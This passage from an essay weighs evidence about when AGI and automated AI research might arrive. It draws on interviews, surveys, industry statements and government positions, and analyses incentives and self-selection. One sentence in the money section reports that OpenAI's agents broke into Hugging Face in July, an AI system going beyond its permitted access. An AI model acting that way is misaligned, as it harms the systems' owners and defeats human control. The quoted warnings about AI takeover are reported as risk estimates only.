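Opinion also differs between companies and universities. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. One professor, though, saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

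The interviews also suggest that the view is more common in Silicon Valley than elsewhere. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there think such self-improvement is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies just want to use AI "to make some money". Researchers familiar with Germany and Britain reported similar doubts. This evidence is second-hand and comes from a handful of people whom the interviewers did not choose at random, so it doesn't show how many researchers in any country hold the view.

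### Why worry about AI is not a forecast

Researchers can worry about AI without holding the near-term view, though people often count everyone who is worried as a supporter of it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. How far that result applies to AI researchers in general depends on who was surveyed and how the question was worded. But a researcher could favour this policy because of what AI is already doing to jobs or cybersecurity, or because they think AGI might arrive in 2050 and governments will need 20 years to prepare.

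In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% of US adults hold this view. But only 5% of US workers in Sacher and colleagues' survey expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030. Most people who want AI to develop more slowly therefore can't be expecting it to take over their jobs within four years.

Experts can also separate the risk of advanced AI from how soon it will arrive. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The same survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. Among the 59 safety leaders, those who expected AGI earlier tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means that differences in their dates account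 for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. The correlation might be stronger in a group with a wider range of dates.

Low concern isn't evidence of a long timeline either. Tech Brew (2025) reported that when University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, 54% said AI had more benefits than risks and only 9% said the opposite. Few named a threat to humanity's existence when asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?", according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* But someone who expects AGI in 2030 might still worry most about propaganda. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models were released, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion now.

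In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless use the University College London survey to argue, fairly, that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats. Readers who judge expert opinion from the news will hear mostly from people with unusually strong views.

A statement about risk implies something about timing only if it includes a date. Someone who gives a 20% chance that AI will seize control from humans by the end of 2029 must give at least a 20% chance that AI capable of doing so will exist by then. A 20% chance of the same disaster at any time this century implies nothing about 2029. Even the 2029 forecast doesn't imply a 20% chance of AGI by then, because an AI might be able to seize control without being able to do most people's jobs.

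### How seriously companies and governments take it

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and several of Anthropic's founders.

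The list shows that people at the top of the industry are concerned about automated research, but not that all 1,171 signatories expect it soon. They asked for the option of slowing down, which would be worth having even if the chance of needing it seemed small. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, holds the near-term view and wrote that the companies are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. But Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, gave a reason for signing that depends only on AI being as transformational as electricity, a comparison Narayanan and Kapoor use to argue for the gradual view.

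In September, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that the rush to self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives" (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to get there first because it considered itself the only responsible company. A day later, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that prominent researchers had backed the warning. They included Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term".

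Christiano went further at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, speaking of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). This implies a high chance that AI will be capable of a takeover within that time. Geoffrey Hinton made a much vaguer claim about timing at the same event, saying that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda's estimate had no date attached, so someone with a median date of 2060 for AGI could agree with it.

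Alarm had also spread beyond the AI industry. In September, mathematicians urged the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to declare an AI "emergency", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026). Mathematicians have little to gain from exaggerating AI's abilities, but their field is one of those where AI has improved fastest, so their experience may not be a good guide to other work.

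Academic researchers also take self-improvement seriously. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that the idea was abstract and futuristic until recently but now seems plausible, though he thinks researchers still lack a clear framework for predicting its results. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest, scheduled a 2026 workshop on it. Narayanan gave the keynote defending the gradual view at the same conference, so both views now have a place in mainstream research.

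Governments disagree about what to do. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 30 November by the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He plans to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on human oversight and disclosing risks.

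The US government has resisted slowing AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's answer: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". This suggests officials think AI is too important to fall behind in, but it isn't evidence that they expect AGI within a few years, since a country might also race for an advantage in ordinary weapons and software.

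Government plans are weak evidence of what officials believe. Suppose preparing for self-improving AI costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage if such AI arrived by 2030. Preparing would then be worthwhile at any probability above 2%. Burnham's warning shows that a major government considers the near-term view worth acting on, but a minister who thought that view was probably wrong could have given the same warning.

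Officials may also know less about AI than the companies do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey of people who work in national security, describes the conversation about AI as "breathless in industry, ponderous in government". If that is right, governments may be acting slowly because of how they work rather than because they have concluded that AGI is far away.

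### Money and self-selection

People who dismiss the near-term view often point out that AI companies profit from it. Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), and investors will pay more for its shares if they think it will soon build AGI. Some of the sceptics Field and colleagues interviewed said such companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors, not academic reviewers.

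A common reply to the accusation that AI companies' forecasts are marketing is that a company trying to sell more AI wouldn't ask anyone to slow it down. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. This answers the simplest form of the accusation, but a warning that a product may become too powerful to control also advertises its power, and an agreement that slowed every company equally would leave the leaders in front. A company would give much stronger evidence of sincerity by slowing down alone. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but it did so after an incident, not necessarily because of a forecast.

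The heads of AI companies do have an incentive to predict AGI soon, and their forecasts are weak evidence whether or not they are sincere. Suppose a company head would predict AGI within a few years with 95% probability if it were near and 80% probability if it weren't. A reader who thought there was a 30% chance that AGI was near should raise that only to about 34% after hearing the prediction. A professor who has doubted AGI for decades would be much less likely to make the same prediction. If the professor's probabilities were 20% and 5%, the reader should go from 30% to about 63%.

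That only works if the reader didn't go looking for the professor. Among hundreds of sceptics, a few will change their minds whatever the truth, and their statements will attract more attention than the silence of the rest. Coxon's resignation is also weak evidence by itself, since a large company will probably lose some alarmed employees whether or not their alarm is justified. But it does show that someone was willing to give up a job over the issue, which is hard to explain with the argument about profits.

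The same suspicion applies to critics. LeCun is raising money for a rival approach, and a scholar who has built a reputation on doubting AI has something to lose by changing their view. Like the companies' incentives, these are easy to identify but hard to measure. Graders have checked the accuracy of company leaders' past claims, with mixed results, but a prediction that advanced AI will arrive soon can come from honest optimism as well as from a wish to raise money.

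Self-selection could make the near-term view look more or less common than it is, even if everyone is honest. Suppose 100 of a field's 1,000 AI researchers hold the view. Half of them join AI companies, but only one in twenty of the other 900 does. The companies then employ 50 researchers who hold the view and 45 who don't. A view held by 10% of the field is now the majority view inside the companies, although nobody learned anything by working there. Among researchers outside the companies, its share falls to less than 6%.

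Employees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the companies. The summit survey has the same selection problem. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to build a career around its dangers, and the organisers accepted that they had selected for people concerned about existential risk. Some attendees may also have read one another's memos before answering, so the 59 answers can't be treated as independent, though the organisers thought many respondents had formed their views long before.

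Sceptics can also opt out of surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of how it framed its questions, according to Scientific American. But Dietterich is one person, and he objected to questions about risk, so his case can't show how far off the survey's dates are.

Surveys have measured differences between groups, but not how much self-selection contributes to them. To find out, someone would have to ask researchers for their forecasts before they chose an employer and again a few years later. Selection would explain much of the gap if future company employees already gave early dates. If their dates moved earlier only after they joined, the cause could be what they saw there, what their colleagues believed, or their new financial interest.

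Self-selection also doesn't make the selected group wrong. People who expected fast progress on AI benchmarks had more reason to join AI companies, and benchmark scores did rise quickly. It would be a mistake to treat their opinions as a random sample, or to dismiss the reasons that persuaded them to join.

### Access and the cost of speaking up

People inside AI companies use new models before anyone else can. A former researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that coworkers remember what AI could do two and four years ago, and all the arguments that it would stop improving, which "just turned out to be false". Academics who can use only public models might therefore underestimate how fast AI is improving.

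But early access can't easily explain the whole disagreement about dates. If employees see each model six months before academics do, that head start alone wouldn't account for a gap of more than ten years between the safety leaders' median and those of the broader surveys. Early access would also have to change what people think the advances mean.

Anthropic's staff and the public also gave similar accounts of what AI can do today, so ignorance of current AI doesn't explain why their expectations differ. Different experiences of using it might, since staff were more than twice as likely as other AI users to say that AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter. Those reports could overstate the time saved, as programmers' estimates did in METR's 2025 experiment. Staff may also generalise too readily from programming to harder kinds of work.

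Former employees could help show how much employees' views reflect inside knowledge and how much they reflect financial incentives, because they have seen a company from inside and no longer depend on it for a salary. The four former employees in Field and colleagues' sample had mixed views about the path to automated research. This is consistent with money shaping employees' views, but also with doubters being more likely to leave or former employees having missed the latest evidence, and four people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

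Social pressure may keep some academics from saying that advanced AI is near. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that someone who raises the subject in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, while company leaders encouraged staff to discuss it. A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough.

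That culture is partly justified, because criticism exposes weak arguments. But if academics hide their real expectations, their public statements will make the near-term view look rarer than it is. Employees who doubt that view could face the opposite pressure at a company whose leaders talk openly about self-improving AI. The evidence for social pressure comes from a few interviewees, so nobody can tell from it how many people keep quiet. Researchers could measure the effect directly by asking a random half of a group for signed forecasts and the other half for anonymous ones.

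Superforecasters have less reason than most to favour either side, since few work for AI companies or have academic reputations that depend on the answer. Yet their median date for AGI in the LEAP survey was close to the experts'. This counts against the idea that everyone without a stake in AI companies would accept the near-term view after considering the evidence. But superforecasters have also underestimated progress on AI tests, so people with little to gain can still be badly wrong about AI.
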